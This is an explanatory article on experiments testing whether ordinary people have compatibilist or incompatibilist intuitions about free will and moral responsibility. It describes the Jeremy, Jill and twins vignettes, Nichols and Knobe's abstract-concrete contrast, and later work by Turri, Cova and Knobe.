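# Are ordinary people compatibilists? Experiments on free will, determinism and moral responsibility

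## The philosophical question and the appeals to common sense

The problem of free will and determinism is whether people could act freely, and deserve blame or praise for what they do, in a world where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Philosophers have long disagreed about the answer, and many on both sides have said that ordinary people agree with them before hearing any arguments. Since 2005 philosophers and psychologists have tested this claim about ordinary people by giving participants without philosophical training a vignette (a short story) about someone in such a world and asking whether that person acts freely or deserves blame. The researchers hope to elicit intuitions, meaning spontaneous judgments about a case that people do not derive from explicit argument. Most participants say yes in many of these studies but no in others, and researchers disagree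 about why.

### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The best-known picture of it comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In an 1820 passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant. If it could also analyse all this information, it would be certain of everything, future as well as past.

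Philosophers now mostly work with a definition that has no such mind in it. Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, defined determinism as a pair of theses. The first is that for every instant there is a proposition (something true or false) that expresses the state of the whole physical world at that instant. The second is that any one of these propositions, combined with the laws of physics, entails any other: if the first proposition and the laws are true, the other cannot be false. Write P₀ for the state of the world at some time in the distant past, L for the laws and P for the state of the world now. Determinism then implies

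□((P₀ ∧ L) → P)

where the box means "necessarily". Van Inwagen restricted what may go into a "state". A description of the world at noon may not include the information that Jones will raise his left hand ten seconds later, because with clauses like that every conceivable world would count as deterministic. *What is Determinism?* describes a close relative of this entailment definition as fairly standard among philosophers who write about free will.

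The two definitions are not quite equivalent. *Surveying Freedom* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2005), the paper that began the experimental work, points out that any world that fits Laplace's picture also fits van Inwagen's definition, but not the reverse. Laws could fix a world's future even if no intelligence could work it out. Neither definition settles whether our own world is deterministic. Some people think quantum physics has shown that it is not, though this remains controversial. The question here is only what would follow if our world were deterministic.

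People easily confuse determinism with fatalism, the idea that an event will happen whatever anyone wants or does. If a student is fated to fail an exam, she will fail however hard she studies. In a determined world, she may fail because she did not study, and it may well be true that she would have passed if she had. Nahmias (2006) explains in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* that determinism makes an event necessary only given the past and the laws of nature, which could themselves have been different.

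Predictability is also distinct from determinism. Someone who has had breakfast with the same friend for twenty years can predict that he will order black coffee, but this does not show that the laws of nature left him no other option. Prediction can also fail in a deterministic system. If the system is chaotic, small initial differences grow into large ones, so an observer with limited knowledge may be unable to forecast an outcome that is already determined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, determinism and predictability have no logical connection for predictors like us.

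Bypassing is the belief that in a determined world a person's desires, beliefs and decisions have no effect on what the person does. Compatibilists and incompatibilists now widely agree that this is a mistake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003). When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks regardless of what the patient has decided. But when someone raises a hand to ask a question, the decision is one of the causes, and without it the hand would have stayed down. This holds even if determinism is true and the decision itself has earlier causes. Philosophers have made the mistake too. Baron d'Holbach, an eighteenth-century determinist, compared man to a swimmer whom the current carries along whether he consents or not.

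This matters when designing an experiment. If a story leads readers to think of fate, and they answer that the person in it is not free, they have revealed a belief about fate and freedom, but their view of determinism is still unknown.

### The positions

Compatibilism is the view that people could have free will and be morally responsible even if determinism were true. A compatibilist need not believe that it is true. Incompatibilism is the view that determinism would rule out both free will and moral responsibility, and its supporters disagree about whether anyone has free will. Libertarians (the word has no political meaning here) think that people do have it, and therefore that determinism is false. Sceptics about free will think that people lack it, and the older kind, hard determinists, think so because they accept determinism. Hard incompatibilists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia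 of Philosophy treats as the successors of hard determinists, think that quantum chance would threaten free will as much as determinism would.

Galen Strawson goes further and argues that free will is impossible for creatures like us whatever the laws of nature are, deterministic or not. Some philosophers therefore class his view as a separate position, but in the experimental literature he usually counts as an incompatibilist.

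Moral responsibility, in these debates, means deserving blame for a bad act or praise for a good one. Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, a review of the experiments, give the example of a person who suddenly hits you. You would probably think that he deserves blame, but you would probably change your mind if you learned that a disease had made his arm jerk or that somebody had threatened him into it. Most philosophers treat free will as a condition of responsibility in this sense. But some philosophers separate the two, holding that determinism might take away our ability to act otherwise and still leave us responsible. The same person may therefore answer a question about free will differently from a question about blame.

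### Two ways of being able to do otherwise

Much of the dispute is about what "could have done otherwise" means. Suppose you ordered tea and later say you could have ordered coffee. You may mean that you would have ordered coffee if something beforehand had been different, for instance if you had slept badly. Or you may mean that you could have ordered coffee with everything beforehand exactly the same, including your thoughts and wishes, the laws of nature and the history of the universe. Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves call the first ability conditional and the second unconditional in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*. Everyone in the debate agrees that determinism rules out the unconditional ability. Many compatibilists think the conditional ability, along with ordinary powers of thought and self-control, is enough for free will and responsibility, while libertarians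 think it is not.

Van Inwagen (1975) gave an influential argument that determinism leaves nobody able to do otherwise. It concerns a judge who can stop an execution by raising his hand at a certain moment. He deliberates calmly, under no pressure and in good health, and keeps his hand down. Let P₀ be the state of the world at some time before the judge's birth, P its state at the moment for raising his hand, and L the laws of physics. The argument is as follows.

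1. Given determinism, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. Had the judge raised his hand, P would have been false.
3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have made P false.
4. Anyone who could have made P false could have made the combination of P₀ and L false, because that combination entails P.
5. P₀ concerns only what happened before the judge was born, so he could have made the combination false only by making L false.
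6. Nobody can make a law of physics false.
7. Therefore, given determinism, the judge could not have raised his hand.

Compatibilists traditionally replied with an analysis of the word "could". On this analysis, "Smith could have saved the drowning child" means that Smith would have saved the child if he had chosen to, which may be true in a determined world. Van Inwagen answered that he had defended each premise on its own merits, and he thought that if the analysis made one of them false, this would count against the analysis.

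The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a more direct counterexample to the conditional analysis. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who does not know this, lets her choose between a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, so the analysis implies that she could have done so, but it seems clear that she could not. Most philosophers gave up the analysis because of cases like this, although Kadri Vihvelin has argued that they did so too early.

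Philosophers still dispute van Inwagen's premises. *No Easy Compatibilism* argues that three recent defences of compatibilism each tacitly give up either the fixity of the past, which step 5 relies on, or the fixity of the laws, which step 6 relies on.

Other compatibilists deny that responsibility requires an ability to do otherwise at all. Harry Frankfurt argued for this in 1969 with a story about a man, Jones, who does something for his own reasons while a powerful onlooker, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never interferes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for his act even though Black's presence left him no alternative. The story convinced most compatibilists but not most incompatibilists. Some incompatibilists argue instead that a free agent must be the ultimate source of what she does, and that she cannot be in a determined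 world, because conditions sufficient for her action were in place before she was born.

### Appeals to common sense

These arguments rest on premises that only one side finds obvious, so both sides have tended to appeal to what ordinary people believe. Robert Kane, a libertarian, wrote in 1999 that most people start out as "natural incompatibilists" and that philosophers have to talk them out of this view with clever arguments. Kane added that compatibilism at first strikes them as what Kant called "a wretched subterfuge". Laura Ekstrom wrote in 2002 that "we come to the table, nearly all of us, as pretheoretic incompatibilists". Galen Strawson (1986) held that libertarian freedom is impossible, but that most people unreflectively believe they have it and that we naturally see determinism as a serious problem for responsibility. Thomas Pink (2004) wrote that we naturally tend to assume that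 freedom is incompatible with determinism.

Compatibilists have made the opposite claim. In 1984 Daniel Dennett wrote that when ordinary people hold someone responsible, it "simply does not matter at all" to them whether the person could have done otherwise. Susan Wolf (1990) recommended her compatibilist theory partly because it seems to fit the whole range of our intuitions about responsibility. In *Free Will and the Burden of Proof*, Lycan (2003) argued that compatibilism is the default position. He was opposing what he described as "widely believed" claims, including that free will is on its face incompatible with determinism and that compatibilists owe an explanation of how the two can coexist. One of his reasons was that everyday claims that somebody acted freely are more plausible than the purely philosophical premises of any argument against them.

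Lycan's statement is mainly about where a reasonable inquirer should begin, and a survey could not easily refute it. Kane and Ekstrom, however, make empirical claims about what most people think before they encounter any philosophy, and these conflict with Dennett's empirical claim about how people blame each other.

The evidence for these appeals to common sense was thin. Nahmias observes that philosophers who called incompatibilism intuitive relied on their own intuitions or on informal polls of their students. Philosophers' intuitions may be shaped by the theories they have spent years defending, and students may be influenced by their teachers. Kane reported that students who hear a compatibilist argument may have an uneasy feeling of being tricked, and Timothy O'Connor wrote that freedom seems to the typical undergraduate to require that determinism be false. Nahmias and colleagues wondered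 whether the professors' own sympathies had helped to produce these reactions. In 2005, they also wrote that no one had systematically tested whether incompatibilism was intuitive. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006), in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, describe the result as two successive stalemates, in which philosophers had conflicting intuitions about free will and then each side claimed that ordinary people shared its own.

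### The prediction

To break the stalemate, Nahmias and colleagues drew a prediction from the incompatibilists' claims. If most people without philosophical training have incompatibilist intuitions, most who read about an otherwise ordinary person in a deterministic scenario should judge that he does not act of his own free will and is not morally responsible. If the compatibilists are right about common sense, most readers should judge that he is free and responsible.

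The readers have to make these judgments assuming that determinism holds in the story. Asking people whether they have free will and whether the world is deterministic would not be enough. Someone who says yes to both probably has a compatibilist idea of freedom. But someone who believes in free will and rejects determinism could be a compatibilist or an incompatibilist, because they may reject determinism for reasons that have nothing to do with free will.

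There is also some doubt about what "natural incompatibilism" means. It might be a readiness to call determined people unfree, or a preference for a kind of freedom that determinism excludes, among people who would still call a lesser kind freedom. The prediction tests for the readiness, so people with only the preference could be mistaken for compatibilists. Nahmias and colleagues therefore treated the two possible outcomes unequally. If the prediction failed, they would not conclude that most people have compatibilist intuitions. They would take the failure as evidence that most people do not express incompatibilist intuitions in such cases, and as a reason to ask incompatibilists for further argument.

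An incompatibilist could object that people have the incompatibilist intuition only when they see what determinism implies. Nahmias and colleagues replied that getting people to see the implications means giving them an argument like the one about the judge, with premises that philosophers dispute. If ordinary people need such an argument to become incompatibilists, then incompatibilist philosophers are talking them into the view, which is the reverse of what Kane had claimed.

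## The case that ordinary people are compatibilists

Nahmias and colleagues tested the incompatibilists' prediction with three stories that describe determinism in different ways. In the first, a computer predicts a man's actions before he is born. In the second, the universe repeats itself exactly, and in the third, genes and upbringing cause everyone's beliefs and values. Most participants judged that the people in all three stories acted freely and were responsible for what they did. The participants were undergraduates at Florida State University, and the researchers excluded anyone who had already taken a college philosophy course.

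### Jeremy and the supercomputer

In the first story, people in the next century discover all the laws of nature and build a supercomputer that can work out the whole future from these laws and the present state of the world. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, the computer deduces that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. This is Laplace's picture of determinism, with a computer instead of an all-knowing intelligence.

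The story does not use the word "determinism". When Nahmias and colleagues asked people in earlier surveys what the word meant, some answered "the lack of free will" or "being unable to choose", and many others thought it meant being resolute. People who define determinism as the lack of free will must call the two incompatible, but their answer doesn't show how they would react to the thesis that philosophers discuss. For the same reason, the researchers avoided suggesting that the laws of nature force people to act or that fate has settled what they will do.

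Participants also had to suppose that the story was true. In pilot studies, a few seemed to reason that Jeremy has free will and so such a computer is impossible, rejecting the story instead of judging Jeremy within it. The researchers therefore first asked whether the scenario was possible, to let people express their disbelief. Most said no. Some thought that no computer could gather so much data, some that people could defy a prediction once they heard it, and some that chaos or quantum theory ruled it out. The researchers then told participants to imagine that the computer existed anyway and that Jeremy knew nothing of the prediction, and asked whether he robbed the bank of his own free will.

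A question on the back of the sheet tested whether participants had understood the determinism in the story. The researchers excluded those who failed it, along with the few who answered "I don't know" to the main question. Some of those who failed may have been incompatibilists who first called Jeremy free and then concluded that his world could not be fully determined. Excluding them would have removed answers that only looked compatibilist. Of the 21 remaining participants, 16 (76%) said that Jeremy acted of his own free will.

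People might have called Jeremy free only because they wanted to blame him for the robbery and assumed that blame requires free will. So a second group read that Jeremy saves a child from a burning building, and 68% said that he acted of his own free will. A third group read that he goes jogging, and 79% said the same. Two more groups answered a question about responsibility instead. In one, 83% judged Jeremy blameworthy for the robbery, and in the other, 88% judged him praiseworthy for the rescue. Each person read one version and answered one main question, so a wish to be consistent with an earlier answer cannot explain why the answers about freedom and responsibility agree.

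Other groups judged whether Jeremy could have chosen not to do what he did. Two thirds said he could have chosen not to rob the bank, but only 38% said he could have chosen not to save the child, and 43% said he could have chosen not to go jogging. Some people apparently think that a person can act freely without being able to choose otherwise. In the rescue version, 68% of one group called the act free, and 62% of another denied that Jeremy could have chosen otherwise. If the two groups were alike, at least 30% of people would hold both views.

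Frankfurt designed his story about Jones and Black to show this combination. Nahmias and colleagues also cite Wolf's proposal that we blame people only if we believe they could have done otherwise but praise them even if they could not. This fits the answers about the robbery and the rescue, but it does not explain those about jogging, which deserves neither praise nor blame. The researchers acknowledged that asking the same people both questions would be a better test.

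### Jill, and Fred and Barney

The second story, which involves no prediction, describes a universe that starts again and again from the same initial conditions and with the same laws of nature, and everything in it must happen the same way each time. In every repetition, a woman named Jill decides at the same moment to steal a necklace. Nahmias and colleagues told participants to assume that this description of Jill's universe was accurate, whether or not they thought our own universe works that way.

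This time each participant answered both main questions, and their order made no difference. Sixty-six percent said Jill decided of her own free will, and 77% thought it fair to hold her morally responsible. The comprehension check asked whether, according to the scenario, Jill makes the same decision every time, and the researchers excluded anyone who said no. This check is quite easy to pass, because someone could correctly report what the story says while still privately assuming that Jill might have decided differently. Later researchers call this error intrusion.

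In the third story, genes and environment together completely cause each person's beliefs and values. The selfish Jerksons adopt Fred and raise him to value money above everything, while the kindly Kindersons adopt his identical twin, Barney, and raise him to value honesty. As adults, each finds a wallet containing $1,000 when nobody is around. After deliberating, Fred keeps the money and Barney returns it, each because of his beliefs and values. Each would have done what the other did if the families had been swapped.

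In this story, the causes of the act are plainly outside the agent's control, since nobody chooses his genes or adoptive parents. Participants also found this story easier to accept than the one about the computer, as fewer called it impossible and fewer failed the comprehension check. In one group, 76% said both twins acted of their own free will. In another, 60% thought Fred blameworthy and 64% thought Barney praiseworthy. These are the lowest responsibility figures of the three stories and, unlike in Jill's case, they are lower than the free will figure.

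Most participants said the twins could have done otherwise, but the 2005 paper is inconsistent about how many. The main text gives 76%, while a note gives a count of 20 to 11, or about 65%. Many participants may have had the conditional ability in mind, because the story describes what each twin would have done after a different upbringing.

The table gives the share of participants who answered yes, with the counts from Nahmias and colleagues where they reported them.

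| Act | Free will | Blame or praise | Could have done otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% (16 of 21) | 83% (15 of 18) | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% (15 of 22) | 88% (16 of 18) | 38% (8 of 21) |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% (15 of 19) | – | 43% (6 of 14) |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% | – |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 76% (26 of 34, both twins) | 60% (21 of 35) | 76% in the text, 65% by the count (20 of 31, both twins) |
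| Barney returns the wallet | as for Fred | 64% (23 of 36) | as for Fred |

### Small samples and later repetitions

These groups were small. For a share p of n participants, a standard method due to the statistician Edwin Wilson gives the 95% interval

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

In the robbery version, 16 of 21 students called Jeremy free, and the confidence interval for the true share among students like these runs from roughly 55% to 89%. The whole interval lies above 50%, so the result counts against the prediction that most people would say no. In the rescue version, 15 of 22 called him free, and the interval extends below 50%. The three versions together give 46 of 62, or 74%, with an interval of about 62% to 83%.

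Comparisons between the versions are much less certain. Judgments of free will differ by eight percentage points between the robbery and the rescue, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −19 to +35 points. Nahmias and colleagues found no significant effect of the kind of act, but they could easily have missed a moderately large one.

Larger samples have since given broadly similar results. In 2020 Thomas Nadelhoffer, one of the four original researchers, and three new colleagues gave versions of the Jeremy and Jill stories to 450 people, who answered on a scale. The figures in Cova's re-analysis of the data, in *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism*, imply that about 71% leaned towards calling the agent fully morally responsible and about 64% towards saying the agent acted of their own free will. Nadelhoffer and his colleagues drew a sceptical conclusion, because many participants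 thought the agent had some chance of acting differently. Among the 212 who put that chance at zero, 62% still leaned towards responsibility but only 48% towards free will.

A large replication project also repeated studies from both original papers. FORRT's *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists them among the project's 39 target studies. About 70% of the project's replications succeeded, but this rate does not show whether the free will studies replicated. No direct replication of the three stories seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

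### Whether readers noticed the determinism

A critic could say that participants paid attention to the computer's prediction and overlooked the determinism behind it. Inarimori and colleagues point out that people may believe a computer could predict human behaviour perfectly even in a world that is not deterministic. The Jeremy story would then measure attitudes to prediction. Nahmias and colleagues replied that it would still be important if most people thought perfect prediction was no threat to freedom. They also had results from the stories about Jill and the twins, which contain no prediction. In one trial version of the Jeremy story, the computer deduced that it was physically impossible for Jeremy to do anything other than rob the bank, and the answers showed the same trend.

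It is difficult to make determinism more obvious than this without changing what the experiment tests. Van Inwagen's definition would require participants to learn what a proposition is and what it means for one to entail another. A more vivid story may introduce a second threat to freedom. Suppose a neuroscientist arranges the beginning of Jeremy's life so that he will inevitably rob the bank. Readers would almost certainly notice the determinism, but if they called Jeremy unfree, it would be unclear whether they were reacting to the determinism or to the neuroscientist's interference.

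In pilot studies by Nahmias and colleagues, almost everyone denied that an agent was free or responsible when someone had manipulated his brain to make him deliberate and act in a certain way. This result shows that participants were not willing to call just anyone free. The researchers suggested telling a similar manipulation story about a world that is not deterministic. If people still called the agent unfree, the likely reason would be the manipulation rather than determinism.

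Nahmias and colleagues said they would withdraw their interpretation if somebody made determinism clearer, without adding any other threat to freedom and responsibility, and found that people stopped attributing them. Two years later, Nichols and Knobe found mostly incompatibilist answers when they asked about people in general in a determined world rather than one named man. Researchers still disagree about whether Nichols and Knobe's description of determinism introduced another threat.

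### From a failed prediction to natural compatibilism

Although the prediction failed, Nahmias and colleagues did not conclude that most people have compatibilist intuitions. Each time, a sizeable minority answered as an incompatibilist would. This could mean that different people have different intuitions, or that the same person can be drawn to both views. The team itself consisted of two compatibilists and two incompatibilists.

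Some participants gave compatibilist reasons, which are better evidence of compatibilism than a yes alone. They said Jeremy acted freely because no outside force compelled him, because he consciously decided what to do, or because the prediction depended on what he would decide. Others in the minority sketched arguments for incompatibilism.

An incompatibilist could still say that ordinary people have a libertarian idea of freedom but don't notice that the stories conflict with it. Nahmias and colleagues answer that this claim needs its own evidence, and that most people's willingness to call Jeremy and Jill free is some evidence against it. They also consider an incompatibilist who appeals to the principle that if we have no choice about A and no choice about B, and A and B together entail C, then we have no choice about C. If A is the distant past, B the laws of nature and C the robbery,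 it follows that Jeremy had no choice about robbing the bank.

Perhaps most people would accept this principle if asked. But most participants called the agent free even though the past and laws described in the stories guarantee the act. Either they do not apply the principle to free choices, or they do not think freedom requires the kind of choice it concerns. If they accept both the principle and the judgment that Jeremy is free, their intuitions conflict, and we would need further reasons to decide which one they should reject.

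Incompatibilists may say that the intuition about choice should prevail because it is more basic. Nahmias and colleagues reply with an experiment by Joshua Knobe about the head of a company who starts a profitable programme knowing that it will harm the environment. Of Knobe's participants, 87% said that he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 29% said that he intended to harm it. Intentions look more basic than intentional actions, yet some philosophers keep the judgment about such cases and give up the principle that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it. The example shows that a basic principle does not always prevail over a judgment about a case, but it does not show that the compatibilist side should prevail here. Nahmias and colleagues admit that conflicting intuitions would be awkward for compatibilists too.

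Cova and Kitano (2014) went further in *Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism*. They reviewed the first decade of experiments, including those with incompatibilist results, and concluded that most people have compatibilist intuitions.

### Everyday stories about what people cannot do

The evidence for natural compatibilism still came from strange stories. In *Compatibilism Can Be Natural* (2017), Turri objected that earlier studies had used long, complicated and far-fetched stories, some so shocking that emotion might have affected the answers, and had not properly checked how people understood the agent's situation. In another study, he had found that people put the probability of an outcome described as "inevitable" and "causally determined" at only 70% to 85%.

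Turri ran six experiments with about 900 Americans recruited online. In one story, a man has promised to deliver a package by four o'clock, but traffic makes it physically impossible for him to arrive in time. In the other, a woman is evaluating an employee who has done excellent work, but the condition of her brain makes it physically impossible for her to give a positive evaluation. For comparison, other participants in the first three experiments read nearly identical stories in which the on-time delivery or the positive evaluation was "guaranteed".

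Participants rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7, one about whether the agent could still do the thing and one about responsibility. They also estimated the chance that the agent would do it. Turri reasoned that if people are natural incompatibilists, they should not attribute responsibility much more strongly than the ability to act. In the impossible versions of the first experiment, ratings averaged 1.96 for ability and 5.25 for moral responsibility to do the thing. Responsibility ratings were only slightly higher in the guaranteed versions, averaging 5.71.

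The next table gives the average ratings from the impossible versions in all six of Turri's experiments. A rating of 4 is neutral. The last column includes only people who strongly denied that the agent could do the thing and put the chance at exactly 0%.

| Statement about the agent | Everyone | Those who fully accepted the impossibility |
|---|---|---|
| Has a moral responsibility to do it | 5.25 | 5.25 |
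| Is morally responsible for what happens | 4.80 | 4.59 |
| Is to blame | 4.11 | 3.78 |
| Is to blame (her attitude to the evaluation described) | 4.78 | 4.93 |
| Deserves blame (her attitude described) | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Should suffer some consequences (her attitude described) | 4.68 | 4.08 |

People were neutral on blame in the third experiment. Turri suspected that they wanted to know more about the agent, so from the fourth experiment onwards he used only the evaluation story and added whether the woman would, on reflection, endorse what she was about to do. The average rose above neutral, by about the same amount whether she would endorse the negative evaluation or reject it. Turri suggests that the extra detail may have made the case more concrete, but he did not test this.

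Inability did reduce blame and responsibility. In the third experiment, the average blame rating was 5.55 when the good outcome was guaranteed and 4.11 when it was impossible. Turri accepts that some widely shared intuitions favour incompatibilism, but he claims that inability does not have the decisive effect that natural incompatibilism predicts.

The delivery story probably doesn't test determinism at all. A driver can be stuck in traffic whether or not determinism is true, and an incompatibilist can agree that he is still bound by his promise. Participants may also have thought that he should have set out earlier. Turri answers that if people regarded responsibility as incompatible with inability, they would be unlikely to judge the man's ability at one time and his responsibility at another. This is not very convincing, since we often blame people who are late for having left too late.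 The evaluation story is better evidence, because a physical state of the woman's brain rules out the alternative and the story mentions no earlier lapse. Experiments that used both stories found no detectable difference in the answers. Still, the evaluation story does not describe her whole world as determined or trace her brain's condition back to a time before her birth.

### Cova's general defence

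Cova argues that natural compatibilism is the best approximation to the truth, although he does not consider the matter settled. He gives more weight to answers about responsibility than to answers about "free will", because some languages seem to have no equivalent of that expression, while practices of blaming and punishing exist everywhere. Most people think the philosophical question is important because of these practices.

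In one of his own experiments, answers about responsibility and free will differed widely. In the scenario, John, a neuroscientist, offers to pay Bill, who desperately needs money, to kill John's aunt. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Bill's responsibility at a little over 2 but his free will at only about 0.6. Some of them apparently thought that acting of one's own free will meant acting without outside pressure. Most philosophers would say that Bill had free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.

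Cova's preference has a drawback, however. Among participants in the 2020 study who said the agent had no chance of acting differently, a compatibilist majority appears only in the answers about responsibility, while answers about free will were almost evenly divided. Someone who thinks the ordinary phrase "free will" matters could reasonably conclude that the result favors neither side.

Cova and Martinez (2024), in *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?*, agree that some participants mistake determinism in the stories for fatalism or bypassing. These mistakes make people more likely to deny freedom, so they can make compatibilists look like incompatibilists but are unlikely to do the reverse. Intrusion is the error that can make incompatibilists look like compatibilists. If researchers could remove only this error, the remaining share of compatibilist answers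 would be a minimum for the true share of compatibilists.

A study by Cova and Thibaut Giraud suggests how high such a minimum might be. They asked 4,430 volunteers to imagine being trapped in a time loop, returning repeatedly to the same moment. When asked whether the other people in the loop would always behave in the same way if the volunteer did not intervene, 72.5% said yes. The volunteers then imagined seeing two men, Bob and Charlie, kill their neighbours in each repetition. Bob could easily be talked out of it, but Charlie could not. Among those who had said yes, 79% judged that Bob acted freely and 91% that he was morally responsible. The figures for Charlie were 81% and 92%.

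About 66% of all the volunteers (72.5% × 91%) both expected people in the loop to repeat themselves and held Bob responsible. This is a high figure, and the sample is about two hundred times as large as the original groups. But volunteers may not be typical. The first question also concerns only whether behaviour will repeat, and a person could expect exact repetition without believing that the past and the laws of nature make it inevitable.

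Cova's last argument is that blame and praise help regulate how people treat each other, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that they evolved, biologically or culturally, for that reason. Requiring that an act be undetermined before anyone can be blamed for it would not help with this. Cova therefore sees no reason why people would have developed an incompatibilist idea of responsibility, and he challenges defenders of natural incompatibilism to give one. His argument gives some reason to expect compatibilist intuitions before looking at any data. It is weaker than the experimental evidence, because a useful practice can come with assumptions that have no use of their own, and a person who readily blames others in daily life may still hesitate when asked about a determined world.

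## The case that ordinary people are incompatibilists

The main evidence for natural incompatibilism comes from a question that mentions no particular person. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, asked whether anyone could be fully responsible in a determined universe, and 86% of participants said no. Some later researchers who described determinism in ways that stress what an agent could not have done found mostly incompatibilist answers about individual people too.

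### Universe A and Universe B

The participants were undergraduates at the University of Utah, and all of them first read about two universes. In Universe A, earlier events have completely caused everything that happens since the universe began. One day John decides to have French fries at lunch. If everything before his decision had been the same, "then it had to happen" that he would decide to have them. Universe B is similar, except that earlier events do not completely cause human decisions. When Mary decides to have French fries there, she could have chosen something different even if everything before her decision had been exactly the same.

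Over 90% of participants said that Universe B is more like ours. This fits an earlier study in which Nichols asked children and adults about a pot of water that comes to a boil and a girl who steals a candy bar. Both age groups were more likely to say that the boiling had to happen, given everything that came before it, than to say this about the theft. Most people apparently reject determinism about decisions, though this alone does not make them incompatibilists.

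Nichols and Knobe then divided the participants at random. In the abstract condition, they asked whether anyone living in Universe A can be "fully morally responsible" for what they do, and 86% answered no (some later papers report 84%). In the concrete condition, participants read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and has decided that the only way to be with his secretary is to kill his wife and three children. Before leaving on a business trip, he sets up a device that burns down the house with his family inside. In this condition, 72% said that Bill is fully morally responsible.

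To test whether the longer story had made people forget that Bill lives in a determined universe, Nichols and Knobe wrote a one-sentence version in which he stabs his family to death. They asked whether it is possible that Bill is fully morally responsible. Half the participants said yes, still far more than the 14% in the abstract condition.

The groups were small. The test statistic Nichols and Knobe report for this comparison is consistent with 18 incompatibilist answers out of 21 in the abstract condition and 10 out of 20 in the short concrete one. With Wilson's method, the 95% interval for the share of incompatibilist answers in the abstract condition is about 65% to 95%, so a majority of students like these would probably give the incompatibilist answer. For the short story about Bill, the interval is 30% to 70%, so the data don't show which answer most people would give.

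The contrast also appeared in a study without imaginary universes. Participants read about a genetic condition that makes people do horrible things and about a cheap pill that now counteracts it. They rated Bill, who had the condition and killed his family, as more responsible than people in general who had the condition before the pill existed. Other researchers have since found the abstract-concrete contrast in several countries.

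Nichols and Knobe accept that their description of determinism may have raised or lowered the overall share of incompatibilist answers, but point out that it cannot explain the difference between the conditions, because both used the same description. The overall share still matters, because natural incompatibilism is a claim about what most people think. The wording could have raised it in two ways. The question asks whether people in Universe A are fully responsible, so someone who thinks they are partly responsible should answer no. The description also says that decisions in Universe A have to happen as they do. As Nichols and Knobe acknowledge, some compatibilists agree that nobody is responsible for what had to happen but deny that determinism means a person has to act as he does. The experiment would count a participant with this view as an incompatibilist.

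### The argument from the abstract answer

Nichols and Knobe conclude that most people, at least in their own culture, hold an incompatibilist theory of moral responsibility. They use "theory" loosely to mean a body of information in a person's mind, which the person may never have put into words. Discussion in a philosophy seminar can easily bring this theory out, which would explain why Kane found his students to be natural incompatibilists.

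The two groups read the same description of Universe A, so if their answers differ this much, different psychological processes probably produced them. The story about Bill can arouse horror and anger, which may lead people to hold him responsible whatever their general beliefs about responsibility. The abstract question gives them little to be angry about, so they have to rely on those general beliefs. On this view, the abstract answer reveals people's theory of responsibility, and emotion interferes with how they apply it in the concrete case.

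Nichols and Knobe call this interference a performance error. In another experiment, participants gave more compatibilist answers about a rapist than about a man who cheats on his taxes, which Nichols and Knobe took as support for their explanation. But they also wrote that "the jury is still out" and that the incompatibilist theory might have no special authority over the reactions that conflict with it. In *Experimental philosophy and the problem of free will*, Nichols (2011) still described the source of the conflict as unclear. Knobe has since withdrawn the claim that emotion explains the compatibilist answers.

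Knobe still defends people's answers to the abstract question as sincere. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), he argues that if an overwhelming majority say nobody could be responsible in a deterministic universe, the most straightforward explanation is that they have an incompatibilist intuition. Critics object that participants misunderstand this universe, since many say strange things about what life there would be like. Knobe replies that these statements show how extreme people's views about determinism are. If a survey about abortion found that some people believe it sends the soul of the fetus to hell, researchers who rewrote the survey until nobody said this would learn less about what those people believe.

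The comparison supports Knobe's claim that the answers are sincere. But someone may deny responsibility in a determined universe only because they have a false belief about what happens there. They would give an incompatibilist answer in the survey, but might give a compatibilist one after learning what determinism implies. Knobe's present view is also weaker than the one in the 2007 paper, because he now thinks that people have a compatibilist intuition as well as an incompatibilist one.

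### Our world or another

The abstract question is about an imaginary universe, which over 90% of participants thought was unlike ours. In *Bringing Moral Responsibility Down to Earth* (2008), Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols tested whether this affects people's answers. The theologian R. R. Reno describes the procedure in his First Things essay *Big Science, Little Consequence*. One group of Utah undergraduates read that many eminent scientists have become convinced that past events always completely cause a person's decision. The other group read the same summary, but about scientists in an alternative universe much like Earth. Both groups then rated how much they agreed that moral responsibility is impossible.

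Students who read about the alternative universe agreed with the statement much more, and the same difference appeared for blame. According to De Brigard (2017), people tended to answer as incompatibilists about the alternative universe and as compatibilists about the actual one (*Responsibility and the relevance of alternative future possibilities*). Neither version described a crime by a particular person, so people can give compatibilist answers even to general questions.

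An incompatibilist could explain this as wishful thinking. People have a strong interest in believing that people in their own world are responsible, and Roskies and Nichols note that we more readily believe what we want to be true. The students may also have doubted the scientists, since most people think that human decisions are undetermined. A student who privately rejected determinism could still hold people responsible without contradicting incompatibilism.

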